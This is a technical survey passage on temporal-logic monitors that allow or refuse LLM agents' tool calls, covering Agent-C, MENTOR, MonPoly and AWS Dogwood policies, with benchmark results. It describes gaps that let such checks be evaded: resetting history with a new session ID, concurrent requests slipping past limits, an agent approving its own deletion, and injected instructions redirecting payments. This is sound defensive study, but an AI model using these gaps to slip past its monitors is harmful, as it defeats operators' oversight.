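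Before and After cannot specify which call comes immediately next, so Agent-C cannot express the chain templates of DECLARE. Combining its rules can also forbid more than intended. Someone who wants a lookup, an approval and a refund in that order might write one Before rule that requires an approval before a refund and another that requires a lookup before an approval. Together, these rules also forbid an approval without an earlier lookup, even in runs that never reach a refund.

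### Rules that conflict during a run

Checking rules separately can miss a conflict between them. Suppose the company adds a rule that the agent may not send any email after closing a case, G(C → ¬F E). The agent looks up an order, obtains an approval, sends a refund, closes the case and then tries to email the customer.

| Trace | Email rule | Closing rule | Both rules together |
|---|---|---|---|
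| L, A, R | Violated for now | Satisfied for now | Violated for now |
| L, A, R, C | Violated for now | Satisfied for now | Violated for good |
| L, A, R, C, E | Satisfied for now | Violated for good | Violated for good |

Separate monitors allow the agent to close the case because doing so does not permanently violate either rule on its own. The agent must then send an email that it is no longer allowed to send. The monitor for the closing rule blocks the email at the next call, but by then the agent can no longer satisfy both rules.

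A joint automaton detects the problem one call earlier. After L, A, R, C, no path leads to an accepting state, so the monitor refuses C, and the agent can send the email before closing the case. The joint automaton also refuses the refund in A, C, R because the refund would require a later email, which can no longer be sent. It does so even though no rule mentions refunds after closing. Agent-C would also find both conflicts because it gives the solver all the rules as one formula.

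These tests check only whether some continuation would comply, which may depend on a tool returning the right result. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) treats the results separately by turning the rules into a game on a finite graph, where the agent chooses a call and the environment chooses the result. Before the agent runs, an algorithm marks as unsafe any call that would, at a given point, break a rule immediately or make a later breach unavoidable. It also marks the calls that make progress towards an open duty.

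In the main example, an agent books a business trip under a company's travel rules. It must check the distance before any booking, and it may not book a flight on a route under 500 km. It must also complete the booking the user asked for, and a failed attempt does not count. The game covers tools and their results but not the tools' arguments, which a solver checks separately. A duty could therefore count as achievable in the game even if the argument rules permit no value for the call that would fulfil it.

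The monitor cannot prevent some conflicts because it can refuse only the agent's calls. For example, a customer might close the case on the company's website while the agent still has to send an email. *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* proposes "metaconstraints", which are rules about the verdicts of other rules. Some metaconstraints give one rule priority over another when both cannot hold, as may happen when a patient has several illnesses and the treatment guidelines conflict. Others activate a new rule when an existing one is permanently violated. For the refund agent, the new rule could require handing the case to a person.

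### What a monitor can enforce by refusing calls

Schneider's work on enforceable security policies showed that a monitor that can only halt a program can enforce only safety properties. Every violation of a safety property becomes certain at some point in the trace, which gives the monitor a point at which to act. The approval rule is a safety property, but the email rule is not, so this kind of monitor cannot enforce it.

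Halting can even cause a violation. If a monitor stops the agent in q2 because of an unrelated rule, the customer has the money but never receives the email. Elkoussy and Perez similarly warn that a forced stop during a multi-step transaction can leave a system in an inconsistent state. They suggest that the right response to a violation depends on the use, and may be to block the call, warn the agent, undo earlier steps or bring in a person.

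Most monitors for agents refuse one call and let the agent continue, which makes them more powerful than monitors that can only halt it. In *Edit Automata* (2005), Ligatti, Bauer and Walker studied still more powerful monitors, which can suppress an action or insert one that the program did not request. An edit automaton could enforce the email rule by holding back each refund until the agent proposes an email, then releasing both in order. It could also let the refund through and send the email itself if the agent does not.

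Both methods are awkward with a language model. The model normally reads the result of each call before choosing the next, and a refund on hold has no result, so the model may not know what to tell the customer or may not write the email at all. Inserting an email works if the company uses a standard notice that ordinary software can fill in, but not if the message needs the model's judgement.

A simpler approach is to treat finishing as an action that the monitor can block. For the refund agent, the monitor would accept the model's completion signal only in q0 or q1. The email rule then becomes a precedence rule that requires the agent to send the email before finishing. This rule is a safety property because finishing in q2 definitely violates it.

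Existing systems handle this signal differently. In MENTOR, the agent finishes by calling a tool named "done", and the system refuses the call while a duty is unfulfilled. Agent-C uses the solver to check whether the trace may end. If it may not, Agent-C still ends the run but marks it as an error.

None of these methods helps if the program crashes, the agent reaches its step limit, or the agent keeps looking up the same order without writing to the customer, since every lookup is a permitted call. In tests by Anand and colleagues on MANTRA, a benchmark of workflows with written manuals, the agent could make up to 40 calls, but after 25 MENTOR let it finish even with duties open. To make sure customers hear about their refunds, a company would need software outside the agent that checks for missing emails and sends them.

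### Making the model choose another call

After a refusal, the model has to find a permitted call that still serves the task. Agent-C makes the model try again before any call runs. With open-weight models, whose word-by-word probabilities are available, it can return to the tool's name in the failed call and regenerate the text from there. With closed models, it has to send the whole prompt again. If repeated attempts fail, Agent-C inserts a harmless call with an error message that the model reads at the next step.

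With the small open model Qwen3-8B, partial regeneration used up to 40% fewer input tokens and 54% fewer output tokens than sending the prompt again. It also completed 42% of ordinary retail tasks, compared with 37%.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* tests Agent-C on τ-bench, which contains 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. A language model plays the customer, and the agent has to follow a written policy. The paper adds 17 adversarial tasks in each domain, in which the customer wants something the policy forbids. Conformance is the share of runs that follow the rules, and utility is the share that follow the rules and complete the task. Conformance with Agent-C was 100% throughout. The table shows the results for the ordinary tasks.

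| Model and domain | Conformance alone | Utility alone | Utility with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

In the paper's main results, Agent-C raised average conformance from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. These averages include adversarial tasks, on which the models did much worse without Agent-C. In adversarial retail runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on its own followed the rules only 23.5% of the time and carried out the forbidden goal 29.4% of the time. With Agent-C, it never carried out the forbidden goal in these runs.

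The preprint and conference versions of *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* give different overall figures for utility. In the preprint's abstract, utility rises from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. In the conference abstract, it rises from 66.1% to 69.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 61.0% to 64.3% for GPT-5. The conference figures are the better ones to use because they match the task-weighted averages of the detailed results.

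In either version, utility rose much less than conformance. On the airline tasks, Agent-C corrected the 30% of runs in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had broken a rule, but utility rose by only 1.5 percentage points. An agent prevented from breaking rules still has to find a permitted way to finish the task.

The 100% measures compliance with the written rules, which Agent-C's design guarantees. The result therefore confirms that the software works, but not that the rules capture everything in the policy. For example, the policy requires the agent to get the customer's confirmation before some actions. The trace does not include the conversation, so the test added a tool named action_confirmed to record the confirmation. A model that called this tool without asking the customer would still satisfy the rule.

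Agent-C also did better than two other guards on most tests with open-weight models. AgentSpec is a rule language for agents, and DynaGuard is a language model trained to judge calls against a written policy. These are the results for Qwen3-32B on the ordinary retail tasks:

| Guard | Conformance | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 25.5% |
| DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% |
| AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% |
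| Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% |

On the airline tasks, however, AgentSpec had slightly higher utility than Agent-C, 38.7% to 35.8%. The average ordinary task also took longer with Agent-C, 480 seconds compared with 333 without a guard.

### When refusals help and when they hurt

Elkoussy and Perez compared ways of responding to a violation, using the same rules each time. Their benchmark has 12 templates for procedures, such as loops and branches, at five levels of difficulty. The tools do simple arithmetic and have names like tool_a, so the model cannot guess the procedure from the names. Seven models each made 360 runs in each of three settings:

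- Baseline: the agent runs freely, and the system scores the finished trace.
- Block-and-warn: the monitor refuses a violating call and explains why, but if the agent immediately repeats the identical call, it runs.
- Soft-block: the monitor refuses violating calls and ends the run after three violations of the same rule.

The compliance score (0 to 1) is the share of rules the trace satisfies, with more weight on rules about the order and number of calls.

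| Model | Baseline | Block-and-warn | Soft-block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 |

Block-and-warn raised compliance for five of the seven models. The two exceptions, Qwen3-Next-80B and Qwen3.5-397B, were the highest-scoring models without a monitor. In the paper's table, soft-block was the worst setting for three models (Qwen3-Next-80B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.6), although the number given in the text is four. Soft-block was the best setting for Qwen3.5-397B.

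Elkoussy and Perez attribute the harm to forced termination, which prevents an agent from recovering after a mistake. The difference was largest for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, at 0.867 when it could continue and 0.530 when the monitor could end the run. Block-and-warn was weaker as a security measure because a determined agent could override it by repeating a refused call, but the models rarely did so.

The monitor intervened most often to enforce two kinds of rule, those on the overall order of calls and those on arguments given in the prompt, with more than 60,000 interventions for each. The paper's appendix defines these rules as requiring only that certain calls occur somewhere in the trace, in the right order or with the right arguments. An agent that makes wrong calls at first could still make all the required ones later, so neither kind of rule has a bad prefix. The monitor must therefore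 have applied a stricter test than the appendix defines.

The rules also leave the agent little freedom. A program generates them from one correct run of each task, and they specify the full sequence and exact number of calls, so they are close to an imperative policy written in declarative form. Without a monitor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right answer in 94% of runs but satisfied only 15% of the checks on overall order. Some of these violations may have been harmless departures from the recorded order, since the arithmetic tools have no lasting effects. The results are therefore better evidence of how models react to refusals than of how often models do harm.

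The compliance score can also serve as a training reward, to reduce the number of calls a monitor would refuse. Elkoussy and Perez trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with a reward that gave half its weight to compliance and the rest to correct answers and similarity to the recorded run. On the full benchmark, compliance rose from 0.562 to 0.775, correct answers rose from 13% to 57%, and the average number of tool calls fell from about 50 to 9. Training makes violations less likely but does not rule them out, so it cannot replace the monitor.

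### Advice about the next call

A refusal can also leave the agent stuck. In one test by Anand and colleagues, a user asked for a business-class flight that the travel rules did not allow, and the right response was to book economy. AgentSpec blocked the business-class booking in 13 of 20 runs without suggesting an alternative, and in 5 of those runs the agent booked no flight. In another test, DynaGuard refused 50 calls in a row, including harmless lookups, because it wrongly applied a rule that required the user's confirmation only for changes.

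When MENTOR refuses a call, it returns the relevant part of the manual and a specific call that would be allowed. If a required step is missing, it suggests that step. If an argument is wrong, the solver searches for a permitted value, such as economy instead of business class. When MENTOR allows a call but a duty remains open, it adds a reminder to the result. The agent can still choose any other safe call. With open-weight models, MENTOR can also prevent the model from generating unsafe calls and make useful calls more likely.

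Anand and colleagues use a strict measure, the probability that an agent succeeds at a task in all five of five runs. With GPT-5.4 mini, written advice raised it in all four domains of MANTRA:

| Domain | No monitor | MENTOR with written advice |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 62% | 77% |
| Sneaky Sasquatch | 49% | 63% |
| Retail | 21% | 40% |
| Airline | 34% | 61% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 gained less, and its rise from 23% to 26% in retail is within the margin of error. Weaker models had more room to improve. On the banking tasks in AgentOrca, another benchmark based on written procedures, Qwen3-8B rose from 37% to 80% and Llama 3.1-8B rose from 0% to 76%.

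These results also depend on language models outside the agent. One translates the manual into rules, and weaker models did this noticeably worse. Another, called the labeler, converts the user's request and free-text tool results into facts the rules can use. In the travel example, it reads the answer to the distance check and records whether the trip is at least 500 km. A wrong label can make the automatic check allow a forbidden flight or refuse a permitted one. Open-weight models did poorly as labelers, but a small one improved after Anand and colleagues trained it on labels from GPT-4.1.

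## Rules about data, causes and elapsed time

A customer has two orders, 17 and 18. The refund agent obtains an approval for order 17 and then refunds order 18. The trace is A, R, which satisfies the approval rule because the letters don't include order numbers. An approval from last month would satisfy the rule too. To exclude these cases, a rule has to compare values across calls and measure the time between them.

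Some of the systems already described can compare values. Agent-C's rules match the order numbers of two calls, and Sapien checks arguments against earlier results. Metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL) can express rules about both values and elapsed time, and Amazon has built a policy language for agents on part of it.

### The refund rule with order numbers and a clock

In MFOTL, predicates with arguments replace the single letters. The predicate approve(x) is true at a position if the call there obtains an approval for order x, and refund(x) is true if the call refunds order x. The logic is "first-order" because it has the quantifiers ∀x ("for every x") and ∃x ("for some x"). It is "metric" because its temporal operators can have time limits.

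Each position i has a timestamp τ_i, and timestamps never decrease along the trace. The timed version of "once" works like this:

O[a,b] φ is true at position i if φ is true at some position j ≤ i with a ≤ τ_i − τ_j ≤ b.

With time in hours, the refund rule becomes

G ∀x (refund(x) → O[0,24] approve(x))

Whenever the agent refunds an order, an approval of the same order must have occurred in the past 24 hours.

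MonPoly, an existing monitor for MFOTL, takes the rule in the form of its violation:

refund(x) AND NOT (ONCE[0,24] approve(x))

At each position, MonPoly reports every x that makes this formula true. Kekatos and colleagues ran a similar rule, where exporting an object requires a consent for that object. The following trace keeps the times from their log, changes the example to refunds, and adds one refund of order 18.

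| Hour | Call | Latest approval of the same order | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | approve(17) | – | – |
| 2 | refund(18) | None | Violation |
| 12 | refund(17) | 12 hours ago | Pass |
| 48 | refund(17) | 48 hours ago | Violation |
| 50 | approve(17) | – | – |
| 60 | refund(17) | 10 hours ago | Pass |

The trace contains two approved refunds of order 17. If they fell within a day of one approval, the rule would accept both. A company that wants a new approval for each refund can add the "since" condition from the past-time rules, now with an order number:

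G ∀x (refund(x) → (O[0,24] approve(x) ∧ Y(¬refund(x) S approve(x))))

The second part requires that no refund of order x has occurred since an approval of order x. Refunds of other orders do not affect this condition, whereas in the version with letters, a refund of order 18 would have used up the approval for order 17.

Amounts work in the same way. If approve(x, m) means that order x has approval for a refund of up to m, and refund(x, n) means that the agent refunds n, the rule is

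G ∀x ∀n (refund(x, n) → ∃m (O[0,24] approve(x, m) ∧ n ≤ m))

This rule checks each refund against the limit but not the total of all refunds, so two refunds of 80 would both pass under an approval for 100. Limiting the total requires adding up the past refunds.

A clock also helps with the email rule. The formula G ∀x (refund(x) → F[0,24] email(x)) requires the agent to email the customer within 24 hours of each refund, so a missing email is a definite violation once that time has passed. A deadline of five calls would never arrive if the agent stopped making calls. The monitor needs a timer to detect the missing email, and at that point there is no call for it to refuse.

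### What the monitor has to remember

The automaton for the original refund policy has four states, but no fixed number of states is enough for the new rule. The monitor has to track which orders have an approval and how old each approval is, and the number of orders has no limit. It therefore keeps a table of approvals with their times. When the agent proposes a refund, the monitor looks for a row with the same order number and a time within the last 24 hours. The time limit also keeps the table small, since the monitor can delete rows older than 24 hours.

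The violation form is useful for a similar reason. The formula NOT approve(x) on its own is true for infinitely many values of x, so a monitor could never list them all. With refund(x) in front of it, the monitor only has to examine the orders in the observed refund calls.

Kekatos and colleagues measured MonPoly processing between 52,000 and about 800,000 events per second on logs derived from recorded agent runs, using 8 to 14 MB of memory. An agent makes far fewer calls per second, so speed is unlikely to be the obstacle. It is harder to get a trace that contains the order numbers, approvals and times the rule refers to.

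### Amazon's temporal policies

Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers rules of this kind in Bedrock AgentCore, its service for running agents. Tool calls go through a gateway outside the agent's code, where a policy engine allows or refuses each one. The engine originally used only Cedar, an authorization language that evaluates each request separately. In the summer of 2026, AWS released Dogwood, an open-source language that extends Cedar with conditions on past events. According to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls*, Dogwood's temporal operators are shorthand for formulas in a subset of MFOTL.

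A Dogwood policy consists of permit and forbid rules. As AWS's *Temporal policies* explains, the engine allows a request only if at least one permit applies and no forbid does. If no rule matches, it refuses the request. A rule with a "when temporal" block applies only if the history satisfies the condition in that block. The main operators are:

- "formerly within", which is true if a matching event occurred in the given period;
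- "since within", which is true if a condition has held ever since an event in the given period;
- "count" and "sum", which count matching events or add up one of their values.

Each call can produce several events. In AWS's *Authoring temporal policies*, the engine records a "request" when it authorizes a call, a "response" when the tool succeeds, and an "error" when the engine refuses the call or the tool fails. Requests carry the call's arguments, and responses carry both the arguments and the tool's results.

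Adapted from AWS's example of approving a sale of shares, and with shortened tool names, the refund rule looks like this:

```
permit (
    principal,
    action == AgentCore::Action::"refund",
    resource
)
when temporal {
    formerly within 24h AgentCore::Action::"approve"::response{
        eventResource: resource,
        input.orderId: context.input.orderId,
        output.approved: true
    }
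};
```

The first lines select the call the rule applies to. The condition then searches the last 24 hours for a successful call to the approval tool. Here, input.orderId is the order number in that earlier call, and context.input.orderId is the order number in the proposed refund. The last line of the condition requires the approval tool to have returned "approved", so a completed call that returned a rejection does not count. The line with eventResource limits the search to events at the same gateway.

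The agent also needs a permit for the approval tool. Without one, the engine refuses every request for approval and records an error instead of a response, so the refund rule never finds what it needs. With unconditional permits for lookup, approve and email, and none for close, the engine decides as follows:

| Calls in one session | Decision on the last call |
|---|---|
| refund(17) | Refused, no approval |
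| approve(17), refund(17) | Allowed |
| approve(17), refund(18) | Refused, approval is for another order |
| approve(17), refund(17) after 30 hours | Refused, approval is too old |
| close | Refused, no permit |

This policy is partly closed and partly open in the process modellers' sense. The list of tools is closed, so the agent cannot close a case until somebody writes a permit for that action. The sequence of permitted calls is open unless a condition restricts it, so the agent may email the customer before the lookup or look up the same order twenty times.

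Dogwood's conditions can refer only to past events, so the language cannot express the email rule. According to InfoQ, AWS plans to add rules about what must eventually happen. Until then, the "since within" operator can express the substitute rule about closing the case, as long as the refund falls within the operator's time limit.

Because the engine records errors, a rule can depend on whether an earlier call was refused. The monitors described earlier could not check such rules because their traces omitted refused calls. One of AWS's examples forbids a transfer if the engine refused a balance lookup in the past three minutes, on the idea that a refusal may signal trouble. But the engine records tool failures as the same type of event, so a brief outage of the lookup service would also block transfers.

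### Permits as alternatives

Because one applicable permit is enough, several permits for the same tool act as alternatives, though engineers can easily write them as if they were joint requirements. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026), a repost of an AWS article, gives seven example policies for an agent that trades on behalf of private-banking clients. Five are separate permits for the trading tool. One requires a market price less than 30 seconds old, and another allows any trade under $25,000 but requires approval above that. If an engineer installed both, a $15,000 trade based on an hour-old price would pass because the second permit allows it.

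The engineer could put both conditions into one permit, but it is more flexible to write a general permit for trades and a separate forbid rule for each way a trade can be wrong. A forbid overrides every permit, so adding one can only make the overall rules stricter. AWS also limits each policy to three temporal operators, so a single permit with many conditions is impractical.

The last of the seven policies has its condition reversed. It should stop the agent from trading after 15 minutes without contact with the human adviser. As printed, it permits trading only when there has been no contact in the last 15 minutes. The explanation and the table of expected results beside the rule describe the intended behaviour, so a reader who checked only those would miss the mistake.

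### Sessions and concurrent requests

The engine keeps a separate history for each session, and the caller chooses the session ID. A caller can therefore get an empty history by starting a new session. If a refund needs an earlier approval, the new session contains no approval and the engine refuses the refund. This is safe, though it may block a legitimate refund. But if a rule allows at most three refunds, a new session resets the count to zero. AWS warns that such limits do not protect against a caller who controls the session ID. The same weakness affects any rule that forbids a call because of an earlier event, such as a ban on external email after reading confidential files.

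Limits can also fail within a single session. InfoQ reports an example from AWS's announcement in which an agent may transfer at most $5,000 in total. The agent sends three requests for $2,000 each before any transfer has finished. A rule that adds up responses allows all three because there are no completed transfers to count, and $6,000 leaves the account. A rule that adds up requests, including the one under review, blocks the third.

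| Request | Total from responses | Decision | Total from requests | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First $2,000 | $0 | Allowed | $2,000 | Allowed |
| Second $2,000 | $0 | Allowed | $4,000 | Allowed |
| Third $2,000 | $0 | Allowed | $6,000 | Refused |

Checking requests one at a time does not solve this. AgentCore already does so within each session, according to HKU SPACE AI Hub, but the check finishes before the transfer does, so the next check can still begin with no response in the history.

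If the engine adds up requests, a $2,000 transfer that fails at the bank still counts towards the limit, and the engine may later refuse a transfer that would have kept the real total under it. For money, this is usually a better error than letting transfers exceed the limit.

The rule for one-time approvals has the same gap and is harder to fix. AWS's version allows a transfer if no transfer has completed since the last approval. It has to check responses because the history already includes the current request, so a rule that checked requests would make every transfer block itself. Two transfers sent at the same moment could therefore both use one approval before either completes. An extra rule for the refund agent could forbid a refund if the session contains more than one refund request for the same order in the past 24 hours. That would stop the duplicate, but also prevent the agent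 from retrying a failed refund.

### What Dogwood gives up

Dogwood's extra conditions make policies harder to analyse. AWS chose Cedar for AgentCore partly because automated reasoning tools can analyse Cedar policies, for example to prove that no rule grants a certain kind of access. InfoQ reports that these tools do not support temporal conditions, which is why AWS made Dogwood a separate language. Dogwood's engine also has to store events, and its checks can take longer as the history grows. AWS offers the open-source interpreter for experiments and does not recommend it for production, where an operator would need authenticated events, trustworthy timestamps and strict separation between customers' histories.

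AWS has since extended the approach beyond its gateway. Help Net Security's *Strands Box* (2026) describes a sandbox for agents on a developer's own computer, with Dogwood rules for shell commands, Python code, tool calls and network traffic. All four share one history, so a rule can block web requests after the agent has read customer data, whether through a shell command or a Python script. This addresses part of the problem of opaque scripts, because the interpreter reports what the script does while it runs. However, the operating system controls access to files that the user has granted to the agent directly, and reading them leaves no event in the history.

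Another AWS product, in preview, helps people write the rules. Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026) reports that a language model drafts policies from company documents and logs, and automated reasoning flags rules that conflict. Before accepting a change, a team can see which recorded calls it would have blocked. It is unclear whether the automated reasoning covers temporal conditions. Checking them against recorded calls would still help catch mistakes, because a reversed condition like the one in the trading example would block many ordinary calls.

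### Five generic rules on recorded attacks

AWS's examples show how to write such rules but not how many attacks they would stop. Kekatos and colleagues tested MFOTL rules on recorded runs from existing benchmarks. They ran MonPoly on the STAC attack chains and applied the same rules to AgentDojo, where all the main results come from runs of GPT-4o without a defence. The study ran no agents, so it measures how often a rule fires on a recorded run but can't show what an agent would do after a refusal.

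The five rules have the same form. Each requires an earlier approval for one class of risky call:

- destroying something, such as deleting a file;
- switching off a protection;
- committing money;
- sending data out;
- operating a device or changing a setting.

A program assigns tools to these classes by searching their names for words such as "delete" or "transfer". It finds approvals the same way, using words such as "confirm" and "approve".

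| Recorded runs | Number | At least one rule fired |
|---|---|---|
| STAC attack chains | 483 | 71.8% |
| Successful AgentDojo attacks | 1,931 | 70.1% |
| Benign AgentDojo runs | 123 | 29.3% |

For STAC, the figure includes only alarms on the final, harmful call. The benign sample is small, and the 95% confidence interval for its alarm rate runs from 22.0% to 37.8%. Even at the lower end, blocking calls under these rules would interrupt more than one ordinary run in five. Kekatos and colleagues consider the rules suitable for selecting runs for human review but not for blocking calls.

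These results provide little evidence about temporal logic. None of AgentDojo's 6,899 GPT-4o runs contains an approval, so the exception "unless an approval came earlier" never applies and each rule fires on every call in its class. A plain list of risky words would give the same results. The lack of approvals explains the high rate of false alarms in banking, where the user's own task often involves a payment. In banking, a rule fired on 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of benign runs, compared with 16.5% and 11.1% in the travel tasks.

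AgentDojo gives the agent one message from the user and then lets it work alone, so the user never gets a turn to approve a proposal. STAC has several user turns, but the user gives approval before the harmful call in only 3 of its 483 chains. Kekatos and colleagues searched 1,980 recorded runs of τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark used to test Agent-C. In 52.5% of them, the user gave permission before the agent changed anything. However, τ-bench does not label attacks, so researchers cannot use it to measure how many attacks a rule would catch.

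The rules missed 136 STAC chains. Kekatos and colleagues attribute the misses to final calls outside the five classes, such as editing spam rules, changing a calendar or appending text to a file. Their worked example seems to be an exception. The agent searches a database, reads an entry, calls a tool named confirm_for_deletion and deletes the entry. The rule does not fire on this harmful deletion because it counts the agent's own call to the confirmation tool as an approval. A refund agent that could approve its own refunds would pass the rule in the same way. The approval has to come from someone other than the agent, and the trace has to show who gave it.

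The STAC rules also contain the mistake illustrated by orders 17 and 18. They check only that the approval and the risky call belong to the same chain, so an approval for deleting one file would count as approval for deleting another. The data contain so few approvals that this could hardly affect the results, but it would matter in a company where approvals are common.

To prevent harm, a monitor has to act early enough. In 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, a rule fired before the final harmful call, and in another 17.7% it fired at that call. The first figure may overstate how many attacks would be prevented. The rules fire on any risky type of call, so some early alarms may have been for legitimate steps in the user's task, and refusing those steps would not necessarily stop the attack.

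Classifying tools by their names was fragile. The first version of the program treated "ack" in a tool's name as a sign of an acknowledgement. Because "slack" contains those letters, the program recorded an approval whenever the agent called invite_user_to_slack, and the rules stopped firing for the rest of the run. Correcting this raised detection in the Slack tasks from 40.3% to 63.9%. With the same formulas but other reasonable ways of classifying the tools, overall detection on AgentDojo ranged from 69.0% to 79.9%, and alarms on benign runs from 26.0% to 43.9%.

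### Known payees

A rule can use other parts of the history when approvals are missing. In one AgentDojo task, the agent reads the user's inbox, looks up past transactions and sends a payment. The calls are the same whether it pays a supplier's invoice or follows a planted instruction to pay an attacker. The difference is that the supplier's account number appears in the past transactions and the attacker's does not. Kekatos and colleagues therefore replaced the generic rule for money with one about payees:

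G ∀p (transfer(p) → O known_payee(p))

The predicate known_payee(p) is true when account p appears as the sender or recipient in earlier account data. A similar rule for office tasks requires an email's recipient to appear in a directory or calendar entry.

| Rule | Fired on successful attacks | Fired on benign runs |
|---|---|---|
| Banking, any transfer | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| Banking, unknown payee | 70.0% | 24.0% |
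| Office, any outgoing data | 42.5% | 15.2% |
| Office, unknown recipient | 39.2% | 10.9% |

In banking, the payee rule reduced false alarms from 11 runs to 6, in a sample of only 25 benign runs, and lowered detection by about nine percentage points. Across 700 benign banking runs from many models, it removed 75 false alarms, a reduction of about 11 percentage points. It could not have added any, because it fires only where the generic rule also does.

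This rule unavoidably causes some false alarms. When a customer pays a new landlord for the first time, there is no earlier transaction with that account, so the monitor cannot distinguish an honest payment from a stolen one. The company then needs the customer to confirm the payment, which again requires a turn in which the customer can respond.

The rule is also only as reliable as the history it reads, and history that an attacker can write into is not evidence that a payee is genuine. Kekatos and colleagues repaired the rule in their test case by accepting an account only from the result of a lookup that the agent had made. Detection and false alarms on the original runs stayed the same. In a similar example from AWS, the agent may transfer money only to an account returned by an earlier balance lookup. This stops the agent from inventing an account number, but a hijacked agent could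 still look up the wrong customer and then pay that customer's account.

### What a trace has to record

None of the three attack collections that Kekatos and colleagues examined contains real timestamps, so they could not test a 24-hour limit on recorded runs. Instead, they tested timed rules on logs they had written themselves. MonPoly gave the right verdict on all 1,400 artificial traces, but the researchers had made the traces to fit the rules. The test confirms that MonPoly handles time limits correctly, but it does not measure how often such rules would stop an attack.

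To make better tests possible, Kekatos and colleagues propose that every event in a trace have twelve fields:

| Purpose | Fields |
|---|---|
| When and in which run | timestamp, session_id |
| Who did what | actor, tool, action |
| What the call affects | object, recipient |
| Where the information came from | source, trust_domain |
| Permission | approval_id |
| Effect on the system | state_before, state_after |

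Checking the refund rule requires the timestamp, the action and the object, which is the order number. The approval_id would link each refund to one particular approval, and the actor field would show whether the agent had approved its own refund. The harness has this information when the call is made, so recording it should take little extra work. But an approval field will stay empty if the benchmark has no approval step.

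### Rules about causes

Even a trace with all these fields only lists events in order of time, and an event may be unrelated to those before it. Suppose an agent reads a confidential salary file for one task and then emails a public brochure to a customer. A rule against external email after a confidential read blocks the brochure, although the company's concern is whether the email contains information from the file.

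The monitor can check that two account numbers are equal, but comparing values does not help much here because a summary of a confidential file may share no sentence with it. PCAS, the system in which Palumbo and colleagues write their Datalog policies, instead records dependencies in a graph. Its nodes are events such as messages, tool calls and results, with an edge wherever one event depends directly on another. The policy then checks whether a path connects the email to the file.

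Datalog suits this question because its rules can refer to themselves. A policy against leaking confidential files could look like this in ordinary Datalog:

```
depends(X, Y) :- edge(X, Y).
depends(X, Z) :- edge(X, Y), depends(Y, Z).
deny(E) :- external_email(E), depends(E, F), confidential_read(F).
```

The symbol ":-" means "if", and a comma means "and". The first rule makes X depend on Y if an edge connects them directly. The second extends this to chains of any length, so if the email depends on a summary and the summary depends on the file, the email depends on the file. The last rule denies any external email that depends on a confidential read. In the example with the vendor's planted instruction, the email to the outside address depends on the internal file, so the monitor refuses it.

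The monitor's decisions are only as accurate as the edges in the graph. Ordinary software can record exactly which inputs it used, but a language model reads its whole context at once, and no one can determine with certainty from outside the model which parts influenced a call. A cautious system therefore adds an edge from each call to everything in the context when the call is made. If the salary file is still in the context when the agent writes the brochure email, the graph shows the email as dependent on the file, and the monitor blocks it just as the rule about order would.

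The graph becomes more useful when work is divided among separate contexts. If one agent reads the salary file and another, which has never received anything from the first, sends the brochure, no path connects the two events. A rule on the combined log would still match an email after a confidential read. If the first agent instead sends the second a summary of the file, a monitor that checks only the second agent's calls would miss the confidential read, but the graph contains a path through the message.

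### Several agents without one shared order

Several agents may also run on different machines whose clocks disagree, so their events may have no reliable common order. Causal Past Logic (2026) is a temporal logic for this situation. It is based on an idea that Lamport introduced in 1978 for distributed systems. One event happened before another if both belong to the same agent and the first came earlier, if the first is the sending of a message and the second is its receipt, or if a chain of such steps leads from the first to the second. An event's causal past is everything that happened before it in this sense. Two events are concurrent if neither is in the other's causal past, whatever their clocks show.

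Suppose the company splits the refund agent into one agent that obtains approvals and another that sends refunds. The formula refund(x) → O approve(x) is unchanged, but "once" now refers to the refund's causal past rather than everything earlier on a shared timeline.

| What happens | By clock time | By causal past |
|---|---|---|
| The approval agent gets approval for order 17 and tells the refund agent, which then sends the refund | Pass | Pass |
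| The approval agent gets approval at 10:00 but tells nobody, and the refund agent sends the refund at 10:01 | Pass | Violation |
| As in the first row, but the approval agent's clock is five minutes fast | Possible violation | Pass |

In the second row, the refund agent could not have acted on the approval, so the refund came after it only by chance. If the agent had been a minute faster, the company would have paid without approval. The causal rule treats this refund as a violation whether it comes before or after the approval.

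A causal rule can also be checked without a central log. Each agent can attach a record of its causal past to every message, and the receiving agent adds that record to its own. A monitor next to the refund agent can then check the local record for the approval. This check depends on the records being genuine, so an agent that can forge a record can also forge an approval.

AgentCore uses a central history instead. Each request carries a token, which the engine uses to link the actions of several agents to one session. AWS says this works only within one account and one region, and that any third-party software in the chain has to pass the token along.

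Rules that limit how often something may happen are hard to enforce without a central history. If two refund agents both learn of the approval for order 17 and send refunds at the same time, the approval is in the causal past of both refunds, but neither refund is in the causal past of the other. Each local monitor finds one approval and no earlier refund, so the customer gets the money twice. To prevent this, the agents have to use a shared service, such as a database that marks an approval as used before any agent sends the refund.

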